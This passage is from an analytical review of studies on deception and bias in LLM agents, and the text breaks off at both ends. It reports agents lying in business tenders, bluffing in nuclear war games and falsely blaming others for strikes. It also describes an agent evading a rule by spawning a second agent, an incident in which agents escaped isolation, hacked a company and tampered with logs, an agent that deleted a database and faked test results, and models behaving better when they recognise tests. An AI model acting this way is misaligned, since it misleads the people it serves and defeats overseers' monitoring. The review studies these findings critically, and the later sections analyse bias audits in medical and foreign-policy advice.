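| Grok 4.5 | 6% | 55% | 3% | ~100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% | 81% | 22% | 99% |

The critics are therefore right that the prompt accounts for much of the behaviour, but the routine rates are still far too high for a system that people rely on without checking. Some of the inducements are also close to orders. In one example, an agent assessing an insurance claim finds evidence against the original conclusion, but its department requires it to keep that conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that complies may be obeying its employer and misleading whoever reads the assessment. Hospital employees get similar instructions, so such compliance is still a danger there, but it does not show that the agent has a deceptive goal of its own.

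The ranking of models also changes with the task. Grok 4.5 looked very honest on long tasks until the researchers added an inducement, and then it was deceptive in nearly every run. A buyer who tests an agent only without pressure could learn very little about how it will behave before a deadline. Another LLM, Claude Fable 5, judged the runs, but its verdicts matched those of human raters in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

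### A tender that neither bidder deserved to win

In the studies discussed so far, the agent misleads the person it works for, but an agent may also mislead outsiders on that person's behalf. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 simulated tenders. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true skills, costs and delivery times. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only the bidders' messages. In a separate step, GPT-4o checked each message against the bidder's private profile for false claims.

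When the instructions did not mention deception and each bidder sent only one proposal, the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen made at least one false claim in 84 to 88 per cent of sessions. The American models had similar or higher rates, at 86 per cent for Grok 4, 90 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94 per cent for GPT-5. Explicit permission to deceive raised the rates only slightly, to between 90 and 98 per cent.

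The scenarios made honesty a losing strategy. In one, a client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder could meet the budget but needed 21 days, while the second could finish in ten days but would charge at least $6,500. Each bidder's stated goal was to persuade the client to choose it, and no one asked it to be truthful. A human salesman might offer a smaller website or admit the delay, but he would certainly be tempted to mislead the client. The 84 to 88 per cent therefore applies to models with a strong reason to lie, and it can't be used to estimate how often they lie in ordinary work.

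Ying and colleagues next let the agents read the result, reflect on it and rewrite their strategies. Without any instruction about honesty, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its messages containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. The researchers conclude that competition favours deception, but reflecting on a lost bid could also teach an agent to write a better proposal, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. The researchers advised another group of agents not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation, although their other instructions still permitted deception. These agents put falsehoods in fewer of their messages, but Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session.

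The best evidence that the agents' false claims were not simple errors is that the agents could recognise their own deception. In a smaller experiment with three models, agents that had reflected freely correctly identified all of their deceptive claims. After the researchers encouraged them to deceive, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30 per cent, sometimes calling a lie a strategic necessity. In the main results, however, the paper reports falsehoods in 88 per cent of Qwen's sessions but only 52 per cent of its messages, and these shares should be equal if each bidder sends only one message. This unexplained gap makes the exact rates less reliable than the general finding that the agents often lied.

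### Bluffing between nuclear powers

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a simulation that makes deception between opponents easy to measure. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose both a public signal of what it would do and a private action. The two sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

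Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled on 72 to 75 per cent of turns, and Gemini on only 50 per cent. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, 60 to 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. On the 40th turn of one game, it signalled nuclear posturing and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike, a jump of 675 points on a scale where full nuclear war is 1,000.

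A change of mind can't easily explain these gaps between signal and action, because the model chose both in the same step. Some models' reasoning traces also stated what the signal was meant to gain. One said that the rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Such cases include the false signal, target and stated purpose needed under the earlier comparison of definitions, although the stated purpose is only as reliable as the reasoning trace it appears in.

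One of Payne's more dramatic examples of deception is weaker than it looks. He argues that GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then exploited it with a sudden nuclear attack. But on the last turn GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, so its signal was accurate. A random accident, which the simulation includes to imitate the confusion of war, then turned the campaign into full nuclear war and surprised the opponent. If the match rates also count actions as changed by accidents, they slightly overstate deception by every model.

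The models were told that neither their own signals nor their rivals' had to match actions, so bluffing was allowed. They were also playing a leader in a genre with many novels, films and histories to imitate. Payne's games don't show whether a model that bluffs its rivals would bluff its own commander, because no model had to report honestly to its own side.

### Blaming someone else for a nuclear strike

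Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, tested what an agent tells its superior. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models in two settings, a war and a biological laboratory. In the first stage, an agent had up to 30 rounds to pursue a goal such as resisting an invasion, while another model made most of the agent's actions go badly. One of the agent's options was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. The agent had the authority to choose this option, but if it asked permission, its superior always refused.

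If the agent took the catastrophic option without asking, the simulation moved to a second stage, in which its superior asked what had happened. The agent could admit what it had done, deny it, answer vaguely or blame someone else. A false accusation was often the most common reply, which is alarming because it could turn one agent's mistake into a war with an innocent country. Averaged across models, deception rates in the war setting were 40 per cent when the agent was seeking dominance and 20 per cent when it was defending its country. In the laboratory setting, they were 54 and 41 per cent.

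The paper's headline figure is much higher, with deception in 91.3 per cent of "cases". A case seems to be one model in one scenario. Twelve models and four scenarios make 48 combinations, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never launched a strike in either war scenario, which leaves 46. Deception in 42 of those gives 91.3 per cent. The finding that models preferred false accusation in 60.9 per cent of cases similarly fits 28 of 46. On this reading, nearly every combination showed at least some deception, but agents did not necessarily lie in nine replies out of ten.

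The fixed menu also makes the deception rates harder to interpret. Three of the four replies count as deceptive, so an agent that picked at random would have a deception rate of 75 per cent, well above any of the four averages. A lower rate therefore shows some preference for admitting the truth. Xu, Li and colleagues also count a vague answer as deception, and the agent knew that confessing could bring a military blockade or a trade embargo. On the other hand, the menu removes the doubt, present in the studies of failed tools, about whether the agent knew the truth, since it had just ordered the strike and the log showed it.

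The simulation dates from early 2025 and used models such as GPT-4o and o1, so its rates describe older models. It would be worth repeating with current models and letting them write their own replies instead of choosing from a menu. A false accusation would be far more worrying from an agent that could write anything than from one that selected it from a list.

### Training against deception, and tests that look like tests

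Developers can train models to deceive less. In the best-known attempt, reported in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tried to reduce covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against such conduct and reason about them before acting. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of runs for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

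Even the lower rate, 0.4 per cent, would matter at scale. At that rate, an agent that handles a million requests a year would act covertly 4,000 times. This is not a forecast, because the tests gave agents more incentive to act covertly than most real requests do.

The more serious doubt about the result is that some of the improvement may have come from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The models sometimes remarked in their reasoning traces that the situation looked like a test. Apollo and OpenAI found evidence that this recognition made covert action less likely, and that the models expressed it more often after training.

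An invented example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could distort the results. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of situations that it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate will be 2.8 per cent. If training then only makes it better at recognising tests, so that it identifies 95 per cent of them, the measured rate will fall by nearly half, to about 1.5 per cent, while the rate in real use will remain 10 per cent.

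Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that treats a nuclear crisis as a game may bluff or launch a strike because nothing real depends on the outcome. Dramatic scenarios are therefore doubtful evidence that a model is deceptive or that it is honest. The broken-tools tasks have less of this problem, since a missing file is an ordinary event and not an obvious test of honesty. Researchers could reduce the problem further by replaying real requests from hospitals or laboratories and breaking one tool in each.

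### Conduct outside simulations

Real incidents avoid the objection that the scenario was invented, but they are harder to interpret. The largest began in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which 1,206 agents were supposed to work in isolation. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *'Oh my god!': 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that the agents found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then tried to edit their activity logs to make it look as if they had followed the rules.

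Tampering with the logs is the most important detail for anyone who relies on agents. It is hard to explain as hallucination or a wish to please, and it alters the record that investigators use to detect deception. Organisations should therefore store logs where agents cannot write to them. However, the article goes too far in concluding that agents would do anything to reach their goals, since about 500 of the 1,206 apparently took no part in the attack.

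In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported further misconduct by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, which took unauthorised actions online during an evaluation (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). This evidence again lies between simulation and ordinary use, because the agents were being tested but acted on the internet.

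Acting without authorisation differs from deception, however. An agent that deletes a file without permission has disobeyed, but it has deceived only if it also hides the deletion, for example by reporting the file as missing.

The broadest evidence from everyday use comes from a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with funding from the AI Security Institute. According to InfoCom's *Αυξημένα περιστατικά παραπλανητικής συμπεριφοράς από τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on the study, the researchers searched thousands of exchanges that users had posted on X and found nearly 700 cases in which chatbots or agents ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people or other software. The number rose fivefold between October and March.

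Cases could rise fivefold without agents becoming more deceptive if five times as many people used agents in March, or if users had become five times as likely to post about strange behaviour. Without the total number of exchanges, nobody can convert the count into a rate. Users are also more likely to post funny or shocking cases on X, and they can invent cases or misread what happened. However, the count also excludes deception that users never discover.

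Some of the cases would not count as deception under a strict definition. For months, Grok reportedly told users that it was passing their suggested edits to its developers, and produced internal messages and reference numbers as proof, although it had no means of contacting the developers. This misled users, but the model may have been continuing the conversation as a helpful employee would, with no representation of what it could and could not do. In another case, a system that had been forbidden to change some code created a second agent to do it, which looks more like a deliberate way around the rule. Chatbots' later admissions that they had broken instructions add little evidence of deception, since a model that tends to agree with its user will often agree with an accusation.

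One case from ordinary work closely resembles the broken-tools experiments. Xu, Yu and colleagues cite a user of Replit, a platform on which agents write software, who reported in 2025 that an agent had deleted a live database without permission and invented data and test results to hide its failures. This is one user's account, but it suggests that agents also behave this way outside experiments.

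### Has an agent deceived anyone in a clinic?

There appears to be no documented case of an agent deceiving staff or patients in clinical use. According to Reuters, Australia said in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, but that was a security failure, not deception during someone's care. The invented Xarelto dose and the fabricated medical records come from simulations. Clinicians noted one hallucination in AMIE's 98 conversations, but this is not evidence of deception because nothing suggests that the chatbot internally represented the statement as false.

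This absence is only mildly reassuring. A clinic would discover a concealed failure only if someone compared the agent's report with its log, and few published studies follow agents through routine care. Suppose an agent tells a nurse that it checked a patient's blood count when the search had failed. If the patient recovers, nobody will have a reason to check the log. Even if she doesn't, investigators may record a missed infection without examining what the agent claimed to have done. A hospital could estimate how often this happens by sampling runs at random each month and comparing every claim to have looked something up with the tool calls. That would take a few hours of staff time, and a year of samples with no false claims would be better evidence than a simulation.

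## Bias in medical advice and how it is measured

Bias in an agent's medical advice can be detected only by comparing how it treats patients whose differences are medically irrelevant. If an agent gives a poor patient worse advice than a rich one, each piece of advice may still look reasonable on its own. Comparing the agent's report with its log can expose a false claim about a blood count, but it can't expose this bias, because the agent may have described every step accurately.

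### What counts as bias, and where it comes from

An embedded bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs, acquired in training, that the facts of the case do not justify. The difference must be systematic because outputs also vary from run to run. An agent that pages a nurse for a white woman with a fever and advises rest for an otherwise identical Black woman might do the reverse the next time. Embedded bias is also narrower than statistical bias, which covers any systematic error. ChatGPT Health underrated about half of the emergencies in the triage test described earlier, but if it did so equally for everyone, that error was not an embedded bias. Some differences are medically justified, as when a doctor asks women but not men about pregnancy before an X-ray.

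Training text is the most obvious source of bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model trained on what such people write can learn the same bias. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four commercial models from 2023 repeated debunked claims about race, including claims about lung capacity and pain thresholds.

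*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who rate a model's answers during training may pass on their own prejudices. But developers also use this kind of training to make models careful about race and sex, so human feedback can increase or reduce bias.

A poorly chosen proxy can create bias even when nobody involved is prejudiced. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives near a good hospital and costs her insurer $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. Software that uses cost to measure need will rate the second patient healthier. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou describes a care-management algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted costs. That algorithm was older software, not an LLM, but a developer who trained a triage agent to keep calls short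 could make a similar mistake.

The scaffold's instructions can also make an agent treat patients unequally. For example, an instruction to favour patients who are likely to attend follow-up appointments might lead a model to rank uninsured patients lower. This bias belongs to the whole system, so a test of the model alone would miss it. It is also the easiest kind of bias to correct, since staff can read and rewrite the instructions.

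### Changing one detail

The standard test for bias uses counterfactual vignettes, which are copies of one case that differ in a single detail. A careful version has five steps:

1. Write a case and fix all its clinical facts.
2. Make copies that differ only in one detail, such as the patient's race.
3. Give each copy to the model many times.
4. Count how often two answers to the same copy differ. This is the noise floor.
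5. Do the same with many cases, and compare the answers for each group.

Many audits omit the fourth step, which can make their results very misleading. Suppose an agent pages the nurse on 80 per cent of runs, whoever is calling. Two identical calls will then produce different answers 32 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). An auditor who runs the call once with a white patient and once with a Black patient will also get different answers 32 per cent of the time, and might wrongly report that race changed the advice in nearly a third of cases.

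The noise floor doesn't solve the whole problem, because counting changed answers can also hide a real bias:

| Pages the nurse for white callers | Pages the nurse for Black callers | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 80% | 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 26% |

In the last row, the agent favours Black callers by ten percentage points, but fewer answers change than if it had no bias. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical agents, warns that a rate of changed answers within the noise floor is not evidence of no effect. Counting how often each group gets the nurse is more informative. If each group made 1,000 calls and the agent paged the nurse 800 times for one and 700 for the other, the gap would almost certainly reflect a real difference. With 20 calls from each, a gap of 16 to 14 could easily be chance.

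Models' medical answers can vary considerably even when the same question is repeated. Young and Matthews cite measurements in which six models changed their clinical decisions in 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of repeats with identical prompts. They also cite an audit of five models in emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of answers. The tasks differed, so the two ranges are not directly comparable, but random variation alone could plausibly explain the lower part of the triage range.

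Some auditors try to avoid noise by switching off random sampling. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which compares a model's answers to the same case with and without one phrase about the patient's background. Switching off sampling removes most of the randomness, but the model remains sensitive to wording. Even a remark that the patient enjoys gardening might change a close decision. Comparing "a Black man" with "a white man" is therefore safer than comparing either with no description, and an irrelevant phrase, such as the gardening remark, makes a useful control.

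### The large studies of 2025

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in Nature Medicine in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often recommended no further tests for low-income ones.

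According to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from UCSF CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these were not clinically necessary. These patients would often have received too much care, whereas medical bias is usually associated with too little. An unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient, and a doctor who suspects a psychiatric problem may stop looking for a physical one.

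A smaller study by some of the same researchers, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), gave ten models 100 cases of stomach and bowel complaints, each in one version without a social description and 33 with one. The clearest differences were in mental-health referrals. The odds that a model recommended a mental-health assessment were 1.63 times as high for patients described as Black and homeless as for patients with no description (95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 1.99). If the models referred 20 per cent of patients without a description, they would refer about 29 per cent of Black homeless patients. The odds were about 1.5 times as high for low-income patients, unemployed patients and Black transgender women.

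The 136,000 responses include only one answer per model for each version and question, so the study could not measure how often a model would have given a different answer if asked again. However, random variation should largely average out over the 1,000 answers for each group. A greater concern is that another LLM wrote all the cases. Two senior gastroenterologists reviewed them, but Levartovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the cases may contain that LLM's biases.

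Liu and colleagues tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on 19 cases with 32 combinations of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and asked each question 25 times. In 11 of the 19 cases, changing at least one of these characteristics significantly altered how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred. Sex had a significant effect in eight cases, ethnicity in seven and income in five. No group consistently did better except insured patients, so a hospital could not correct the problem by adjusting all the answers in one direction.

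In their treatment advice, the three models more often recommended pain medication for men, and more often referred ethnic minorities, uninsured patients and poor patients to other hospitals. The researchers suggest that such referrals may amount to refusing treatment. They also asked the models to invent cases for medical students, and the results varied greatly by model. Men made up 79 per cent of Ernie's invented patients with high blood pressure, compared with 42 per cent in national data. Qwen included ethnic minorities at about twice their real rate, while Baichuan included none.

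Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing care plans, 100 for each of 96 patient profiles. Plans for low-income patients were 10 per cent less likely to recommend changes to the patient's surroundings, and plans for older patients were 33 per cent more likely to cover pain management. The repeats make chance an unlikely explanation. But every plan concerned the same event, in which a heart patient became angry after nurses failed to insert a drip, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of care.

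### Newer models and null results

Young and Matthews ran the newest and most careful of these audits in November 2026. They tested 17 models on acute-pain cases, using 24 combinations of model and settings. Each patient was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian and either a man or a woman. Some versions of a case stated the patient's race and sex, while others only implied them through a name such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington, because telling a model the patient's race might reduce the bias in its answers. They compared each patient with a white man in the same case.

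None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main part of the study showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Without that correction, about 69 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, even if no model were biased. Using names instead of explicit labels did not reveal any bias either.

For pain ratings, the study showed that nearly all differences were small, which is stronger evidence than failing to find any. On 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is less reassuring because, in a smaller test of four models, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid, which would be a serious inequality. The panel also consisted mainly of small or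 inexpensive models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so it gives limited information about the leading models.

The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's race or sex. The white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the model and its settings. Two hospitals using different models could therefore each treat all races alike and still give the same patient very different care.

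ChatGPT Health also showed no significant effect of race or sex, but that result is weak evidence that there is none. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it underrated the urgency of 17.0 per cent of cases with Black patients and 14.3 per cent with white patients. Their data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of 8 percentage points for white patients to one of 14 points for Black patients. In one version of the diabetic ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health underrated the emergency for four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time.

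Large samples can make trivial differences statistically significant. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a better outlook than men. The difference was 0.043 points on a five-point scale, which could hardly affect treatment. GPT-5.4 showed no sex effects.

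Together, the studies suggest that social circumstances now affect models' advice more consistently than race does. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit that compared models' priorities with patients' outcomes. Mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but mentions of race, language or insurance did not. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race and paid less attention to homelessness. Or homelessness may be relevant to care more often than race is, and models may have learned to give it too much weight.

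### When ancestry or homelessness should matter

Results are hardest to interpret when a condition is more common in some groups. Wang and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds was at higher risk of obesity. The models chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most of them usually rated Black and Hispanic children at higher risk than white children. In the United States, obesity is in fact more common among Black and Hispanic children than among white children.

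Whether this is bias depends on how one reads the phrase "all other conditions are equal" in the question. If it covers diet, exercise and family income, race should add little, and the best answer is probably that the risks are equal. If it means only that the parent has mentioned nothing else, the prevalence figures are relevant. The comparison between city and country children was even less clear. Western models tended to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one. Each group's answer may reflect the pattern in the country that produced most of its training text, and could mislead a parent who lives elsewhere.

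A useful test is to ask what a detail such as ancestry is evidence of, and whether that is already known from the rest of the case. Suppose an inherited blood disease affects 1 in 400 people in one group and 1 in 40,000 in another. If a patient has unexplained attacks of pain, her ancestry is a good reason to test for the disease sooner. Once the result is back, her ancestry adds no information about whether she has the disease, and it should not affect how much pain relief she gets. Similarly, an agent has medical evidence for applying different body-mass thresholds to Asian patients, but not for doubting an Asian patient's account of her pain.

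Homelessness can rightly change what an agent recommends. A homeless woman with a fever may have no thermometer, nowhere to rest and nobody to notice if she gets worse, so it is reasonable to ask her to come in when a caller with a family at home could wait. But homelessness alone doesn't justify referring someone with bowel trouble for a mental-health assessment. Higher rates of mental illness among homeless people might justify asking about the patient's mood, and the referral should then depend on the answer.

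Auditors who treat every change as bias therefore risk penalising good care. The open-model triage audit told its models to ignore housing and other non-clinical details, so any change in the answer is easy to interpret. A real triage agent with the same instruction might send a homeless patient back to the street. The best test is whether a change matches what doctors would recommend for that patient, and UCSF CODEX reports that the differences in Omar's study did not.

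### From written cases to real patients

It is unclear how often biased answers like those given to vignettes would lead to harm in a hospital. Vignettes may exaggerate the danger, since they often state a patient's race or income in the first line, while a real record may include it among pages of test results. A doctor may also reject the advice. But vignettes may miss bias that works through details they do not vary, such as dialect. Even cases based on real data have gaps. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* built cases from the records of a German medical helpline, which contain nothing about people who never contacted it.

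Evidence from actual care is almost entirely missing. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review published in October 2026, tabulates four studies. Three recorded patients' age and sex and one recorded race, but none analysed whether the tool was less safe for some groups than for others. At least some could have done so with the data they already had.

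A hospital could check an agent for bias by following up the patients it had advised to stay at home. If 1 per cent of white patients and 3 per cent of Black patients needed emergency care within two days, the agent would probably be underrating Black patients' symptoms. Staff would have to contact the patients and not just count those who came back. People who can't easily reach a hospital may never return, so counting returns alone could make the group with the worst access to care appear the safest.

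Vignettes supply all the facts in advance, so they also miss bias in how an agent gathers information. Suppose an agent interprets blood counts perfectly, but orders them for 95 per cent of well-off callers with a fever and 85 per cent of homeless ones, and advises rest whenever it has no count. It will miss 5 per cent of the dangerous infections in the first group and 15 per cent in the second, but a vignette that included the blood count would show no bias.

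Gathering information could also reduce bias, because a model with a test result has less reason to rely on a stereotype. There is too little evidence to say which effect is larger. *Instability Floors* examines agents, but it treats its comparisons between patient groups as only descriptive. Mount Sinai said in 2025 that Omar's team planned to simulate multi-step conversations. A good test would give a simulated patient the same hidden record each time and change only her background. The auditor could then compare the agent's questions, choice of tests and final advice.

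### Are clinicians any fairer?

Clinicians show many of the same differences, some of which have been found in the treatment of real patients. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which men and women reported similar pain, but 56 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women received an opioid. Other American studies have found that white patients were more likely than others to get pain treatment. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* lists experiments that resemble the audits of models, including one in which clinicians viewed computer-generated patients of different sexes, races and ages.

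The pattern is not universal. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, a study of more than 30,000 visits to a hospital in Jerusalem, found no meaningful difference in how long men and women waited for triage. It did not measure later stages of care, such as a doctor's choice of treatment, where differences could still arise.

The tested models may therefore be fairer than many clinicians on pain. Whether they are also fairer on mental-health referrals is unknown, because nobody has given clinicians and current models the same cases with the same changes to the patient's background. Even if they were equally biased, a model's bias would affect more patients than any one doctor's, because every hospital that installed the model would get the same slanted advice.

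### What debiasing achieves

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard the patient's background. In Omar's study, according to UCSF CODEX, prompting reduced bias in 67 per cent of cases for GPT-4o. This is a worthwhile gain from a few added sentences, but a third of cases did not improve, and a reduced bias can still be large. The 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* also found prompting and debiasing algorithms promising, and called for validated methods before LLMs enter clinical practice.

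Removing race from the record often fails to hide the patient's identity. In research outside medicine that Young and Matthews cite, models made racist decisions from dialect alone, and the text of anonymised CVs still revealed who had written them. Removing race also discards information the agent needs for some patients, such as an ancestry that makes an inherited disease likely.

Retraining can do more than a prompt to reduce bias because it changes the model itself, but auditors must then check more than the model's final answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats a model's accuracy, the stability of its answers across patient groups and the stereotypes in its explanations as separate properties. A retrained model might recommend the same painkiller for everyone but still describe one patient as "demanding", which could influence the next doctor who reads the note.

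Majority voting reduces random error, but it can leave a gap between groups unchanged or widen it. If an agent pages the nurse for 80 per cent of white callers and 70 per cent of Black callers, at random within each group, a majority of five runs will page her for about 94 and 84 per cent. Both groups are better off, but the gap is still about 10 points. If the agent pages her for 55 and 45 per cent, voting widens the gap from 10 points to about 19.

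A more promising approach is to separate the two decisions that a patient's background can affect. The agent would first judge how urgent the symptoms are from a record without social details, keeping ancestry only where it bears on a diagnosis. It would then see the full record and adapt the plan to the patient's circumstances. This second step could make care more urgent but never less. If the woman with the fever were homeless, for example, the agent could use that fact to get her to a hospital sooner, but not to take her symptoms less seriously. The approach still needs testing, and it would not remove every bias, since dialect and other clues would remain in the first record.

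## Bias towards countries and towards researchers

Doctors can usually agree on what a patient needs, so an auditor can judge whether a change in an agent's advice was justified. Foreign-policy experts often disagree about what a state should do in a crisis, and reviewers often disagree about how good a paper is. So if a model treats countries or authors differently, it is hard to tell whether the difference is justified or comes from an embedded bias.

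### Advice to different states

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Experts wrote the scenarios about an "Actor A" and an "Actor B", and the researchers then replaced these labels with the names of real states, which produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state that dislikes an old border treaty can accept it or send troops into the disputed area.

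When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The models were also generally less willing to recommend intervention to China and Russia, and for Gemini the gap between Russia and Britain was more than 10 percentage points. Some scenarios suited only certain states, but the results were much the same when the researchers kept only the scenarios shared by all five countries. The later published version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models.

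It is unclear which states this favours. A hawk might think the models gave the United States good advice and China timid advice, while a dove would think China got the better advice. Because the benchmark has no correct answers, it shows that the state's name affects the advice but cannot show which advice is wrong.

### Checking models against real votes

The United Nations Security Council records every vote, which provides a firmer basis for testing bias towards countries. In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, Choi, Choi and colleagues used its records from 2013 to 2024 to test four models on the five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution. They asked the models which of two members was more irresponsible, had them rank the members on topics such as chemical weapons, and told them to vote as each member's representative on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. Overall,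 the models favoured Britain, France and the United States and disfavoured Russia, while their treatment of China varied. But most models judged the United States harshly when asked about it directly and favoured it in the simulated votes, so any single test could mislead.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, gave each test a reference point, which for the simulated votes was the state's real vote. A model scored +1 if it voted yes where the state had voted no, −1 for the reverse, and half a point where one of the two votes was an abstention. The table shows the totals over the 66 drafts.

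| State | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| Britain | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |

All four models overestimated how supportive the Western members had been. Mistral's 24.5 for the United States equals mistaking a no for a yes on more than a third of the drafts. Some of this probably comes from a general tendency to predict support for resolutions, since the models also tended to overestimate support among ten elected members, such as Japan and Brazil. The totals also depend on how each state voted, since a state that always voted no can only get a positive score and one that always voted yes can only get a negative one. Even so, this is the best evidence of bias in the study, because it compares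 the models' answers with actual votes.

The other reference points are more debatable. In one test, the researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a permanent member had vetoed them, and asked which one. Depending on the model, the models named Russia about 37 to 89 per cent of the time and almost never named Britain. GPT-4o-mini named the United States most often, about 60 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues count every such answer as bias against the state named, because nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But the models were told that somebody had, and Russia is a sensible guess because it has used its veto more than any other member in recent years. It would be fairer to compare the models' answers with each state's share of real vetoes.

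The reference for how cooperative a state is also comes from its votes. A yes counts as 0.5, an abstention as 0 and a no as −1, with adjustments for drafts the state helped write. By this measure, China has the best record of the five on maintaining peace and security. In six of the Council's eight functions, every model judged China less cooperative than its votes implied, which the researchers count as bias against China. An analyst who considers it uncooperative to abstain on a resolution against an aggressor would give abstentions a negative score, and some of the apparent bias could then disappear.

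Giving models better information seems to reduce bias. When Choi and colleagues let models look up relevant documents and review their own answers, bias fell and the simulated votes became more accurate, particularly for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. Telling a model to be fair may help much less. In one part of *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini was told to judge rival accounts of historical events as a "Chinese patriot". It chose China's account of every event involving Britain and China, and adding an instruction to avoid bias did not change this. The model may just have been following the "patriot" instruction, but a military agent could also have standing instructions that favour one side.

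### The language of reasoning

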